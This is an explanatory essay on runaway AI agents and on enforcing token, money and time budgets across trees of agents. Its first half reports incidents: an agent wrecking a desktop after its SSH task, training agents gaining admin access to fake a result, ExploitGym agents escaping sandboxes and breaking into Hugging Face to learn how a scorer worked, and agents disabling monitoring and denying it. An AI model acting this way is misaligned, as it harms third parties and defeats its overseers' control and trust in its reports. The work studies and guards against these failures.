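Anthropic treated this mainly as a problem of instructions. Its engineers added rules to the prompts that match effort to difficulty. A simple query gets one agent making three to ten tool calls, and only complex research gets more than ten subagents. At three to ten calls each, the 50 subagents would have made 150 to 500 calls for a simple query. The engineers also had the lead agent write more detailed briefs, because a vague one, such as "research the semiconductor shortage", had led several subagents to do the same work.

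Heavy token use was not a fault in itself, though. According to ZenML's *Building Production Multi-Agent Research Systems with Claude*, the system used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat and outperformed a single agent by 90.2% in Anthropic's internal tests of research tasks. Differences in token use explained 80% of the variation in performance. More tokens don't always help, as the simple queries show, but they often do, so a cap low enough to prevent all waste would probably also spoil the difficult research the system was built for.

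The rules in the prompt avoid this by allowing more effort for harder questions. But the lead agent still has to recognise when a question is simple. If it mistakes a simple question for complex research, the same rules call for more than ten subagents.

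## Extreme means in pursuit of modest tasks

An agent that misjudges a task can also do serious damage, sometimes in a short, inexpensive run. In 2024, Buck Shlegeris, head of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, used a simple scaffold to let a Claude model run commands on his laptop. He asked the agent to connect to his desktop computer over SSH, a standard way to control one machine from another. He didn't know the desktop's network address, so the agent scanned his network, found the machine and logged in. That completed the task, and the agent should have stopped there.

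Shlegeris had walked away, and when he came back ten minutes later the agent was still working. It had checked the desktop's software and installed updates, including a new kernel, the core of the operating system. It had investigated why the updates were slow, then edited the settings that control how the machine starts. Shlegeris was amused and let it continue, and afterward the desktop would no longer start. Ezell and colleagues mention this unusable computer in their work on incident analysis.

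The agent went too far after the connection had already worked, when it had no failed attempt to repeat and no check left to pass. The user or the scaffold could have prevented the damage by ending the run after the login, or by giving the agent an account that couldn't change the system. Most of the more serious cases of 2026 began instead with agents that could not finish the tasks people had given them.

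### Blocked tasks in training

OpenAI describes two such cases in its technical report on a July 2026 break-in by its agents. Both happened before the break-in, during reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives a reward when it succeeds.

On 8 May, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet that referred to files on Google Drive. It couldn't open them because it had no internet access. OpenAI had not meant to set an impossible task. After reasoning for a long time, the agent tried unsuccessfully to break into an internal store of software packages, one of the few services it could reach, so that it could get online.

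Another agent had to publish a post on a practice social media site with an "updated" time of noon on 22 April 2025. The site offered no way to set the time. The agent explored its environment, gave itself full administrator control and used it to change the time. It received a positive reward.

The second task is about as bounded as a goal can be, since a timestamp that reads noon can't be improved. But the task had no proper solution, so only an improper one could pass, as with the mistyped total in the basket test. Training makes this worse because a reward makes the model more likely to use the same method again, whereas a retry loop leaves the model unchanged. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model earns the reward in a way that the designers did not intend.

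### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 cybersecurity tasks. In each task, the agent must exploit a given weakness in a program to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the attack worked. The agents ran in sandboxes, closed environments meant to keep them off the internet. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that block such work in its products to measure the models' full ability. Most of the later activity came from a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and did not intend to release. The rest came from GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

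On 8 July, agents got out to the internet and began leaving each other messages in the package store. Several inferred that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, might hold material about their tasks. They got in by exploiting flaws in the company's software together with login details that other people had left exposed online. By 11 July, they were running commands on its servers, and less than 13 hours later they had administrator access to several of its computing clusters. The intrusion ended on 13 July.

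The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. According to The Decoder, Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days in its forensic analysis. Agents also used exposed accounts at other companies and took over parts of OpenAI's own research systems. OpenAI says its customers' data was not affected. OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced it.

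No task required any of this. Each had one flag to find, and the whole set was finite.

### Agents that already had an answer

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined the agents' motives. Two staff members from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 1,200 agents had used the improvised message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

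The agent that started the main board had concluded that its task was impossible, because the weakness it had to use could not reveal the flag. It posted a request for ideas. Within hours, other agents found a way to work out the flag for any task without attacking the target program. As METR understands it, they could have submitted these flags and received full marks.

The agents held back because the instructions permitted them to use only the named weakness, and they had read in the published paper on ExploitGym that a scorer might check how they obtained the flag. They did not know that OpenAI had left out this check. They spent the next few days looking for ways to fool it, and they attacked Hugging Face largely to find out how the check worked. METR classified the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to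 it, and 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier runs. The Decoder describes the aim as stealing solutions, but that seems to have been only part of it.

This is close to Arbital's broomstick. The agents already had a winning answer, but they took more drastic steps because they doubted it would count. The broomstick always has a little doubt that no evidence can remove, whereas these agents shared one specific false belief. Correcting it would probably have ended much of the search, though the result would have been dishonest.

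Some agents also decided that more certainty wasn't worth the risk. One abandoned a planned experiment on the scorer after estimating that the flag it already had was more than 90% likely to be right. It estimated that the experiment could help in less than 5% of cases and had perhaps a 20% chance of ruining the run. Other agents risked their own tasks to gather information for the group. An agent that cared only about its own score would rarely do that, although some of the volunteers reasoned that their chances were already close to zero.

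METR's evidence has limits. OpenAI set the period, agreed on the questions with METR and could remove non-public information, though METR states that these cuts left out nothing important to its conclusions. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the team relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and caught it making errors. They did not have time to check the classification of motives in detail.

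### Hard tasks and long runs

OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%, in many attempts. Yet 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from this group. An unsolved task was therefore far more likely to come up there than one that some model had solved:

(0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47 times.

Agents were also more likely to join the board when OpenAI allowed them more reasoning effort, which let them write more text to think through the task before and between actions. Some were allowed far more than OpenAI's products permit. The models rarely gave up on a task, and as time went on they turned to forbidden methods. OpenAI concludes that persistence is valuable but can amplify misaligned behaviour.

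Difficulty and time are hard to separate in the first result because an agent stops when it solves its task, so the agents with unsolvable tasks had the most time to explore. The second result helps separate them because OpenAI chose the effort levels, so they don't simply reflect how hard each task was. But it doesn't show whether long reasoning makes an agent more willing to cross a limit or just gives it more chances to find the board.

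Also, an unsolved task may still be solvable. ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be exploited through the named weakness. That is more than the share of unsolved tasks, possibly because models obtained some flags by other means.

Even agents with an unsolved task usually did not join the board. OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents. If it launched 20,000 and spread them evenly over the tasks, about 4,400 had an unsolved one. Only 1,200 agents joined the board, so at least 70% of those 4,400 did not.

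### Helpful agents that meet an error

The figures from the incident have no comparison group, but a controlled experiment from May 2026 partly fills this gap. In *Agent Meltdowns*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) gave agents simple jobs, such as summarising a file or fetching data from a web page. Nobody attacked or misled the agents. Some runs simulated an ordinary error, such as a missing file, a refused permission or a nonexistent page, and in matching control runs the same job worked normally.

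The experiment covered seven kinds of error, five scaffolds, and models from OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic. A language model graded the runs using 13 categories of unsafe behaviour that human reviewers had helped to define. These categories include searching unrelated private files, bypassing access controls, contacting strangers and making false claims in the final report. In a test of the grading, the model agreed with human experts on 96.5% of behaviours and 89.2% of severity ratings.

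| | Without errors | With errors |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 406 | 2,000 |
| Unsafe behaviour of medium or high severity | 1 case | 1,297 runs |
| Unsafe steps per 1,000 | 0.41 | 66.8 |

Almost 65% of the runs with errors therefore contained unsafe behaviour. The agents left about half of these behaviours out of their final reports. More reasoning effort did not reduce the rate, and OpenAI's data does not suggest that agents become more careful when they think for longer either.

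One agent only had to fetch a data file, but the server kept refusing because it had received too many requests. The agent widened its search until it found the site owner's CV, took an email address from it and emailed the owner to ask for the data. It then searched the owner's public code for the missing file until time ran out. In another run, Claude Code was looking for a dataset that had never existed. It reached a missing page, worked out that something was blocking the site, and stopped to record what it had found. But the run was in goal mode, which overrode the agent's decision to stop, and it then bypassed the block and kept searching.

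An agent can cause serious consequences without breaking into anything. While setting up the study, Jha and colleagues asked an agent to open a text file that didn't exist on a researcher's website. The agent found the researcher's public code and read every text file in it, including a well-known safety test that contains requests for help with biological weapons. OpenAI's systems flagged and blocked the account, and the matter eventually reached the university's administration and campus security.

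The comparison is good evidence that the errors caused the behaviour, because little else differed between the two sets of runs. The 65% rate calls for more caution. The control figures cover only runs in which the agent succeeded. For GPT-5, 120 of the 228 runs with errors on each scaffold involved a missing web page, so the average depends heavily on that situation. The categories also range from reading a few files too many to exposing passwords, so the rate doesn't mean that two in three errors lead to something like the attack on Hugging Face.

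Errors made runs two to three times as long, and runs with unsafe behaviour were longer than other runs with errors. In a preliminary analysis, Jha and colleagues found that stopping agents when they take many more steps than usual prevents unsafe behaviour only with a large loss of usefulness, because it also stops agents that are recovering from an error in a legitimate way.

### Rewards, other agents and missing safeguards

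An obstacle explains why an agent looks for another route, and training may partly explain why it chooses a forbidden one. OpenAI reviewed the written reasoning from the training runs behind its research model and found that cheating and attempts to probe systems outside the task had both increased over time. In one task, an agent that had to recreate a software library without seeing the original found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a reward. The research model had also trained during the weeks when agents could already use the package store to reach the internet and leave messages, so the methods used in July were partly familiar.

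This explanation is plausible but untested, because OpenAI has not published a comparison with a model that never received such rewards. METR's investigation did not cover training. Jha and colleagues found the problem in more than one company's models, but those models may also have learned from badly designed rewards. OpenAI says that reward hacking occurs in all current frontier models.

Messages from other agents helped the attack spread. About 20% of the agents on the board were acting against Hugging Face before one of them confirmed that it could read files on the company's servers. Within hours, participation passed 90%. OpenAI had trained its models to collaborate through an official tool, and METR notes that the agents may have treated requests on the board as instructions. One agent acknowledged that the attack was out of scope and then reasoned: "task impossible, peers doing it.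 We should continue."

But messages can't explain how such behaviour began. The spreadsheet agent tried to break into the package store on 8 May, four days before the first request for help that OpenAI found there. The agents in *Agent Meltdowns* went too far without receiving any messages from agents working on other tasks.

The agents had some sense of limits. One declined to join because it recognised the activity as malicious. Another had credentials that would have let it delete Hugging Face's servers but didn't do so, though it kept exploring. A third vetoed a plan to email the owner of a dataset because it would mean manipulating a real person. METR found that such concerns rarely changed what agents did, and that no agent tried to alert a human.

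The remaining explanation is that the usual safeguards were missing. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises systems outside its task while working on ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with a production scaffold and system prompt (standing instructions that precede the user's request) instead of the simpler prompts used for research models. OpenAI's report attributes the drop to the ChatGPT scaffold in one passage and the Codex scaffold in another.

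If the result holds up, neither a hard task nor a history of rewarded cheating makes extreme action inevitable, and the instructions and software around the model can provide much of the missing limit on means. The experiment changed the instructions and software together, so it doesn't show which matters more. The Codex system prompt includes instructions to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions. The ExploitGym instructions also included a limit, but it was written as a condition for passing, and many agents treated it as a check to get past.

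A hundredfold reduction may still be too small for a very large run. Applied to the 1,200 agents on the message board, it would leave 12. One agent found the 14 Hugging Face logins and shared them with the rest, and it took only one to discover how to run commands on the company's servers. OpenAI also has a review mode in which a second model examines any action that needs extra permissions. In preliminary tests on records of the attack, this mode would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run examined.

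### Other incidents and how people find them

The task in ExploitGym is to attack software, so it is perhaps less surprising that agents attacked more of it than they should have. A case from June 2026 began with a more ordinary request. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent entered the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and accessed public and non-public files. *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (Health Tech World, 2026) describes the work as a health research task. The agent could have reported that some of the data wasn't public. The published accounts don't establish whether it met an obstacle first, so the case provides little evidence about the explanations above.

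An extreme action can go unnoticed for weeks. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that the agent reached four Australian government systems on 18 June. OpenAI discovered this in mid-August, during a review of older activity prompted by the attack on Hugging Face. It emailed the government at a public inbox on 10 September, 84 days after the event.

OpenAI has since disclosed that agents weakened its internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, and that one agent then denied doing so, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

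METR keeps a wider catalogue, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, with 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against the user's intention. It scores each case for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond its scope, and for deception, meaning what the agent did to hide its actions. Both scales have four tiers, ranging from agents that stayed within the task's bounds to agents that resisted people actively investigating them or trying to shut them down. A Claude model then ranks the cases within each tier. For overreach, it considers how hard the same thing would have been for a human to do, and for deception, how hard the behaviour would have been to discover.

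Of the 44 cases, 25 involved both overreach and deception, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case. That may not hold for every future case, since some agents in the Hugging Face incident falsified small parts of their records.

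The catalogue can't be used to estimate how often agents do such things. METR took 18 cases from its own tests, choosing the most interesting from more than 100 solutions it judged to be cheating. Another 21 come from Anthropic's reports on its models, three from an OpenAI blog post and two from anonymous companies. Anthropic may have a large share only because it publishes more detail. Shlegeris's broken desktop might not qualify, because METR counts only deliberate violations and his agent may have thought it was helping.

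## Enforcing a budget across a tree of agents

METR's 44 incidents were discovered after the agents had acted. A budget takes effect earlier because it ends a run at a fixed point, whatever the agent is doing, so nobody has to judge whether the agent is making progress.

### Why the limit has to come from outside the loop

No tool can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or loop forever, a result that goes back to Alan Turing in 1936. Suppose a program called Checker could always tell. A programmer could then write a second program, Contrary, that runs Checker on Contrary's own code and does the opposite of what Checker predicts, for example looping forever if Checker predicts that it will stop. Checker's prediction would be wrong either way, so Checker can't exist.

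Some loops are predictable despite the theorem, such as one that counts to ten. But predicting whether even a short program will stop can be as hard as settling a famous problem in mathematics. For example, a program can search for a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis and stop when it finds one. It runs forever if the hypothesis is true, so predicting whether it stops would settle the hypothesis. A repair loop is harder still to predict, because each step depends on a model's output and often on servers that the developer doesn't control.

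The scaffold can count steps from outside the loop and end the loop at the limit, so there is no need to determine whether it would have ended by itself. The agent must not be able to edit the counter, which is a real concern now that agents have weakened OpenAI's monitoring during ordinary tasks. The scaffold also needs a time limit, because if a single step hangs, the count never reaches its limit.

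### What to limit, and where

| Limit | What it ends | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | A loop that keeps calling the model | A few very expensive steps |
| Tokens | Long conversations and long answers | Retries by ordinary software, which use no tokens |
| Money | Spending on models and paid tools | Work on machines the user already owns |
| Time | A step that hangs, or a retry rule that runs all night | Many agents working at once |
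| Depth | Subagents that keep starting further layers | Hundreds of subagents in one layer |
| Number of subagents | A wide fan-out | One subagent that never finishes |

No row covers a cheap, irreversible step such as changing a live price, which calls for limits on access instead.

Limiting one quantity often fails to control another. Khan, who compiled the catalogue of overruns, tested how well frameworks that cap the number of steps kept spending to a target of about half a cent. With a model that wrote long answers, spending reached almost 14 times the target.

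The scaffold can enforce a limit without the model's cooperation because it makes the calls and can refuse to make another. If the limit is only in the prompt, the model may plan with it in mind, but nothing happens if the model exceeds it. Ye and Tan compared eight agent frameworks and found that all of them could cap the number of rounds and set a timeout, but none had a rule that kept the combined budgets of an agent and its subagents within the original total.

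The company that runs the model can enforce limits too. Khan lists caps on the output of a single call, account-wide spending limits at OpenAI and Anthropic, and a budget for each session on Amazon's Bedrock service. Software on the user's side can't bypass these limits. However, they can't divide a session's budget among several agents or cover two providers at once, so Khan recommends using them as an outer limit, with finer limits in the scaffold.

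### Checking after a call or reserving before it

A scaffold usually receives a call's token count only when the call ends. If it checks the running total against the budget, it can block the next call but can't undo the last one. In one of Ye and Tan's tests, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 by the time the monitor halted it.

If *n* agents share a budget *B* and no call uses more than *m* of it, checking the budget after each call keeps the total overshoot below *nm*. That is small relative to *B* for one agent making short calls, but not for fifty agents with long conversations.

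The alternative is to set aside the highest possible cost before the call:

1. The scaffold counts the input tokens and sets a cap on the output.
2. It deducts the cost of both from the budget, or refuses the call if too little is left.
3. It makes the call.
4. It compares the reservation with the actual cost and refunds the difference.

Suppose an agent calls Claude Fable 5.2 with 10,000 input tokens and an output cap of 4,000. At $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, the scaffold reserves 8 + 16 = 24 cents. If the model writes only 500 tokens, the call costs 10 cents and the scaffold refunds 14. A budget of 30 cents then has 20 left. A second identical call would probably cost 10 cents again, but the scaffold has to refuse it because the reservation is 24 cents, unless it lowers the output cap to 3,000 tokens, which reduces the reservation to 20.

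Khan compared the two approaches on a retry loop with a cap of two cents. Five common setups, which either counted steps or checked costs after each call, exceeded the cap in all 30 trials. A version that reserved money before each call never did. The trials were nearly identical because Khan used the model's most deterministic setting, but the reserving version also stayed within its cap in 160 other runs that varied more.

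### The price of a safe estimate

Reservations are typically several times the actual cost because models seldom use their whole output allowance and the input token count may also be an estimate. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), rules of thumb such as four characters per token can be 20–40% off for code or languages other than English. Khan found that an estimate for Anthropic's models could be too low by a factor of 1.88 when a request contained complicated tool descriptions, and doubled the estimate as a precaution.

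Over 5,190 calls, Khan's default method reserved 6.2 times the actual cost on average. The median was 2.5, so the ratio must have been much higher for some calls. A method that adjusts to earlier calls lowered the median to 2.1. Asking the provider for an exact count brought the ratio close to 1, but added about 0.9 to 1.7 seconds to every call.

In a test with a real agent framework, Khan gave an agent 40 small tasks and a five-cent cap. The scaffold allowed 22 tasks, on which the agent spent $0.0404. It refused the other 18 because the remaining money, about a fifth of the cap, was too little for another reservation.

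Hidden reasoning makes the cost even harder to estimate, because many models write long reasoning that the user pays for but never sees. Khan puts it at 5 to 50 times the visible output and reports that the usual cap on output doesn't always limit it. A reservation based on that cap can be too small, in which case the budget is no longer guaranteed. A developer can add a generous allowance, but Khan observed reservations of 12 to 40 times the actual cost on such tasks. It is better to set the provider's limit on reasoning first and then reserve for the full amount.

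The refund also depends on an accurate report of the cost. Khan simulated a provider that reported only half of what each call cost, and 666 of 1,000 sessions went over budget. The average excess across all sessions was 14%. When the provider reported only a fifth, every session went over, by 138% on average. Comparing the running total with the true bill after every three calls reduced that average to 23%. Khan cites four reports of missing or wrong usage figures in one framework.

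### Budget conservation

Reservations keep one agent within its budget. In a tree of agents, the budgets also have to fit together. Let *B*ₐ be the budget of an agent *a*, and let *c*ₐ be what it spends on its own calls. The rule at every agent is

*c*ₐ + (the sum of the budgets it hands to its subagents) ≤ *B*ₐ.

If every agent obeys this rule, an agent and all the agents below it never spend more in total than that agent's budget. Talluri, Anne and colleagues (2026) prove this by induction, starting at the bottom of the tree, in *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation*.

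*Agents without subagents.* Such an agent spends only *c*ₐ, and the rule requires *c*ₐ ≤ *B*ₐ.

Suppose agent *a* has subagents and the claim holds for each of them, so that a subagent and everything below it spend at most that subagent's budget. Then *a* and everything below it spend at most *c*ₐ plus the sum of the subagents' budgets, and the rule keeps this total within *B*ₐ.

Applying the second step layer by layer eventually reaches the main agent, so the whole tree stays within the original budget.

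One can easily write a weaker rule by mistake that leaves out *c*ₐ and compares only the subagents' budgets with the parent's. A parent with 100,000 tokens could then give them all to its subagents and use another 100,000 itself. If every agent did this, a tree with *d* layers of subagents could use *d* + 1 times the original budget. Talluri and colleagues notice this problem partway through their proof and fix it by adding the parent's own use. But their illustration still follows the weaker rule. Its three subagents receive 30 rounds and 100 tool calls between them, which is everything the parent has, so the parent couldn't take any steps of its own.

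The induction also requires a finite tree. Talluri and colleagues assume that every run is finite, but a budget can guarantee it. If every new agent uses at least 1,000 tokens, a budget of 100,000 tokens allows at most 100 agents. Each agent's loop must end for the same reason, provided that every pass uses tokens. A retry rule in ordinary software may use none, so the system also needs a time limit.

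Tokens, money and the number of subagents add up across a tree, but depth and the running time of parallel agents do not. Four subagents that each run for a minute in parallel take one minute in total. A parent therefore only needs to give each subagent the same deadline it has, and allow each one fewer layer of subagents than it is allowed itself. Talluri and colleagues add up seconds as well, which is safe but wastes time when agents work in parallel.

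### Dividing 100,000 tokens

Suppose the main agent has 100,000 tokens for the basket test. It keeps 20,000 for itself and gives 20,000 to each of four subagents:

20,000 + 4 × 20,000 = 100,000.

The first subagent starts three helpers. It keeps 5,000 tokens and gives each helper 5,000, which leaves the total for the tree unchanged.

The second subagent uses 12,000 tokens and fails. A retry can use the remaining 8,000, and the parent may add some of its own 20,000, but it can't grant a new 20,000. If every attempt came with a new allowance, three attempts by each of the four subagents could use 240,000 tokens, or 260,000 including the parent's own. When retries draw on the same pool, the number of attempts doesn't affect the maximum.

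The third subagent finishes after 5,000 tokens, and its unused 15,000 go back to the parent, which can use them for the retry. Ye and Tan recommend pooling unused budget like this and holding back 10–15% at the start for coordination and surprises. They suggest shares in proportion to each part's difficulty, or equal shares if the difficulty is unknown.

### Agent Contracts and checks before the first call

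Ye and Tan build these rules into a written contract for each agent. It lists what the agent receives and must deliver, which tools it may use, how many resources it may consume, how long it has, what counts as success and what ends the run. Every contract ends in one of four states: fulfilled, violated, expired or terminated from outside. When an agent delegates work, it issues smaller contracts from its own.

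To test this, three agents researched, analysed and reported on 50 topics, with a total budget of 100,000 tokens per topic. No violations of the conservation rule were found, meaning that the budgets the system handed out never added up to more than the total. But agents could still exceed their own budgets, because the agent that used 56,000 tokens on a budget of 40,000 took part in this experiment. If the other two had used all of their combined 60,000, the run would have reached 116,000.

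The variance in report quality was also 26.7 times lower with contracts, but most of that difference came from one disastrous run without a contract. When Ye and Tan left that run out, the variance was 1.4 times lower. Their clearest result is still the 90% reduction in tokens on programming problems.

Talluri and colleagues' system draws up the whole tree of agents and budgets, then verifies the conservation rule in one pass before it calls any model. The computation grows in proportion to the number of agents and links, and each later check during the run takes less than a millionth of a second. They present this as an advance on Agent Contracts, but Ye and Tan's system also checks budgets as it hands them out, so the main difference is timing.

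A check before the first call is useful when the plan is known. If an agent decides halfway through to start another subagent, the scaffold must check again. The parent's own token use isn't known in advance either, so the plan has to give it a fixed share, like the 20,000 tokens above, which the scaffold must enforce during the run. Talluri and colleagues measured the speed of these checks and tested their system on a simplified stand-in for coding work, but not yet on full programming tasks.

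### Two subagents, one balance

The proof assumes that each token belongs to one agent at a time. A shared balance can break this assumption, as it did for the three subagents in Khan's fan-out case. If two subagents both see 10,000 tokens left and each use 8,000, they use 16,000 together.

A lock prevents this by letting only one subagent use the balance at a time. The first subagent takes the lock, reserves 8,000 and releases the lock. The second then finds only 2,000 left and has to wait or give up. The lock must cover both the check and the reservation, because otherwise the second subagent could read the balance before the first has made its reservation.

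Khan proposes a remedy that doesn't rely on the programmer remembering to use the lock. In the programming language Rust, a value has one owner at a time. If code tries to use a value after handing it over, the compiler, which turns source code into a runnable program, rejects it. Khan's budget is a value of this kind that can't be copied. Spending from it replaces the old budget with a smaller one. Splitting it replaces the parent's budget with two that add up to the same amount.

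Khan tested the remedy on the same fan-out case, in which three subagents share 60 units and each estimates 31 for a call that actually uses 23.

| Version | Budget | Subagents allowed to run | Average spending | Trials over budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared counter, no lock | 60 | 3 of 3 | 69 | 30 of 30 |
| Shared counter with a lock | 60 | 1 of 3 | 23 | 0 of 30 |
| Rust, budget split three ways | 60 | 0 of 3 | 0 | 0 of 30 |
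| Rust, budget split three ways | 100 | 3 of 3 | 69 | 0 of 30 |

The properly locked counter stayed within the budget as reliably as the Rust version, and got more done with 60 units. Splitting the 60 units three ways left each subagent with 20, too few for a reservation of 31, so none of them ran. The locked counter was still stricter than necessary, because 37 units were left after the first call and its refund, enough for a second call if a refused subagent had waited.

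Rust adds protection against programmers' forgetfulness. Khan wrote three versions of the faulty program in Rust, and the compiler rejected all of them. This matters for large projects with many contributors, but most agent frameworks use Python, which has no such check. Rust's check also works only within a single running program. For an agent without subagents, Khan found that a four-line counter did equally well.

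### Crashes, duplicates and late completions

Agents that run on different machines can lose contact with each other, and a lost reply can break a budget that every agent has respected. In October 2026, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, gave an example with a budget of two payments, one for worker A and one for worker B:

1. B makes its payment.
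2. A sends its payment, but the reply gets lost.
3. The controller waits, concludes that A has crashed and refunds A's payment to the budget.
4. B uses the refund to make another payment.
5. A's original payment goes through.

The workers have made three payments on a budget of two. No wait would be long enough to solve the problem, because the controller can't tell a payment that never happened from one whose confirmation is late.

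Zhu and Wang's solution resembles escrow. Before a worker acts, it reserves part of its budget for that one action. If the reply goes missing, the reservation stays locked until one of three things happens. The receiver can confirm the action and its cost, which then comes out of the budget. It can instead prove that the action never happened and never will, which requires it to block the old request permanently. If the receiver does neither, the controller writes off the reserved amount, and nobody can use it again.

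At every moment, the parts of the budget must then add up:

available + in transit + reserved + uncertain + spent + written off = original budget.

If a worker gets no reply and resends a request, the receiver must recognise the duplicate and return the earlier result instead of paying twice. Each request therefore carries a fixed identifier, tied to a specific action and its maximum cost to prevent a worker from reusing it for a different payment.

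Two groups of agents that lose contact can't safely share a balance that covers only one payment, since both might spend it. They can continue independently only if each already has its own share. Separate shares may leave money idle in one group while the other runs out. Zhu and Wang accept this loss, along with the amounts written off, to avoid the risk of overspending.

They checked the method by exploring many possible orders of events in a small model and by deliberately crashing a pair of programs that shared a database. The budget held in every sequence of crashes, retries, duplicates and late completions that they tested. When they put the unsafe refund back in, the tests detected it. The tests covered the accounting and did not use live models. The guarantee also requires every costly action to go through a gateway that enforces the rules, so it doesn't cover an agent that finds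 another route to the payment system.

For ordinary model calls, a simpler version is usually enough. Khan notes that if a scaffold cancels an answer while the model is still writing, it may never receive the final cost. The scaffold can then count the full reservation as spent, which may waste a few cents but never understates the bill.

### How models behave when they know the budget

Hard limits stop an agent even if it hasn't finished its task. An agent given its budget could plan to finish in time, so many systems also put the budget in the prompt. In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026), for example, the scaffold gives the agent its total token budget and, after every step, reports how many tokens the step used and how many are left. Before each step, the agent must state how many tokens it will use and then keep to that number.

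Such prompts help, but models don't reliably follow them. Ye and Tan cite TALE, a method that includes a token budget in the prompt. It cut token use by 68% with less than a 5% loss of accuracy, but models often exceeded the budget when it was tight. Ye and Tan also describe BATS, which keeps agents informed of their budget for tool calls. In tests of BATS, a larger budget alone didn't improve results, but agents used it better when they were told how much was left.

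Budgets are hard to enforce partly because agents misjudge how much work remains. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded five models as they solved box-pushing puzzles, searched for answers, fixed software and managed a simulated warehouse. They replayed each run one turn at a time and asked the same model how much more it would need, or whether the task had become impossible. In all 20 combinations of model and task, the models underestimated how much more they would need more often than they overestimated it. On runs that eventually failed, they still judged success possible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Most judged the task impossible only in the last fifth.

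The models' warnings were still useful. Lin and colleagues calculated that if the scaffold stopped a run the first time the model declared the task impossible, it would save between 28% and 64% of the tokens spent on failed runs and lower the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. GPT-5.2 Instant saved the most but also wrongly gave up most often. The savings were close to zero on the search tasks, where runs were short.

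Models that are better at a task aren't necessarily better at estimating the resources it will take. On the search tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded most often, but its ranges for the resources still needed contained the true figure 23% of the time, compared with 37% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Training raised a small model's accuracy at a simpler judgement, whether a box-pushing puzzle was still solvable, from about 26% to 90%. Even after further training, its ranges for the resources still needed contained the true figure only 47% of the time.

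Newer models can still lose track in a more basic way, by starting a process without working out how many tokens it will use. In *Agent in a Bottle*, Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues (2026) gave agents millions of items to process, such as product descriptions, and a budget of 5 million tokens. That was far too few to ask a model about each item, so the agents had to build a method that used fewer tokens. They could check their remaining budget at any time and knew that the scaffold would stop them at the limit. Even so, 21 of 60 runs hit the limit, and eight of those had not delivered the required file. In one of the eight, GPT-5.6 Sol noted that it should monitor the budget, then launched a script that called the model thousands of times. The budget ran out soon afterwards.

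### When a budget cuts off good work

The main objection to budgets is that some of the runs they stop would have succeeded. Sonthalia and colleagues tested this by repeating the 21 stopped runs without enforcing the limit. Some results improved greatly. Claude Opus 5's average score on detecting AI-written text rose from 0.71 to 0.93, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. GPT-5.6 Sol more than doubled its score on extracting product details. Each repeat was a fresh attempt, so luck may explain part of the gain, but probably not all of it.

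Across the whole experiment, though, the budget was not the main reason for poor results. In 48 of the original 60 runs, the agent's cheap solution did clearly worse than the same model answering each question directly. Removing the limit lowered that number only to 47. Other agents failed with plenty of tokens left. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite once opened a file, saw the first 49 lines and concluded that there were only 49 items. It declared the job finished with 4.95 million tokens unused.

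Time limits can do more damage. Ye and Tan gave an agent 50 logic puzzles in three modes that differed in time limit and amount of reasoning.

| Mode | Time limit | Solved | Timed out | Finished with a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent | 30 seconds | 35 | 13 | 2 |
| Economical | 60 seconds | 38 | 7 | 5 |
| Balanced | 90 seconds | 43 | 5 | 2 |

The last column assumes that timed-out puzzles count as unsolved. On that assumption, 13 of the 15 failures in the urgent mode were timeouts. Some of those runs would probably have succeeded with more time, but the balanced mode also allowed more reasoning, so comparing the modes can't separate the effect of more time from the effect of more reasoning.

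A developer can reduce the loss without giving up the limit. The agent can save a usable answer early and improve it afterwards, which would have helped the eight runs that delivered nothing. The scaffold can warn the agent while it still has enough budget to finish or report what it has found. The scaffold can also pause the agent at the limit instead of discarding its work, and let the parent add tokens from its own share, so that the parent's budget still limits the total.

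Whether an extension is worthwhile depends on how likely it is to succeed. If fixing a bug is worth $50 and another $2 of tokens has a 10% chance of fixing it, the extension is worth $5 on average and the developer should pay for it. With a 1% chance, it is worth 50 cents and the agent should stop. The best way to estimate the chance is from records of earlier runs, for example by finding what share of the runs unfinished at 50,000 tokens had succeeded by 100,000. The agent's own estimate is likely to be too high.

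## Whether bounded parts make a bounded whole

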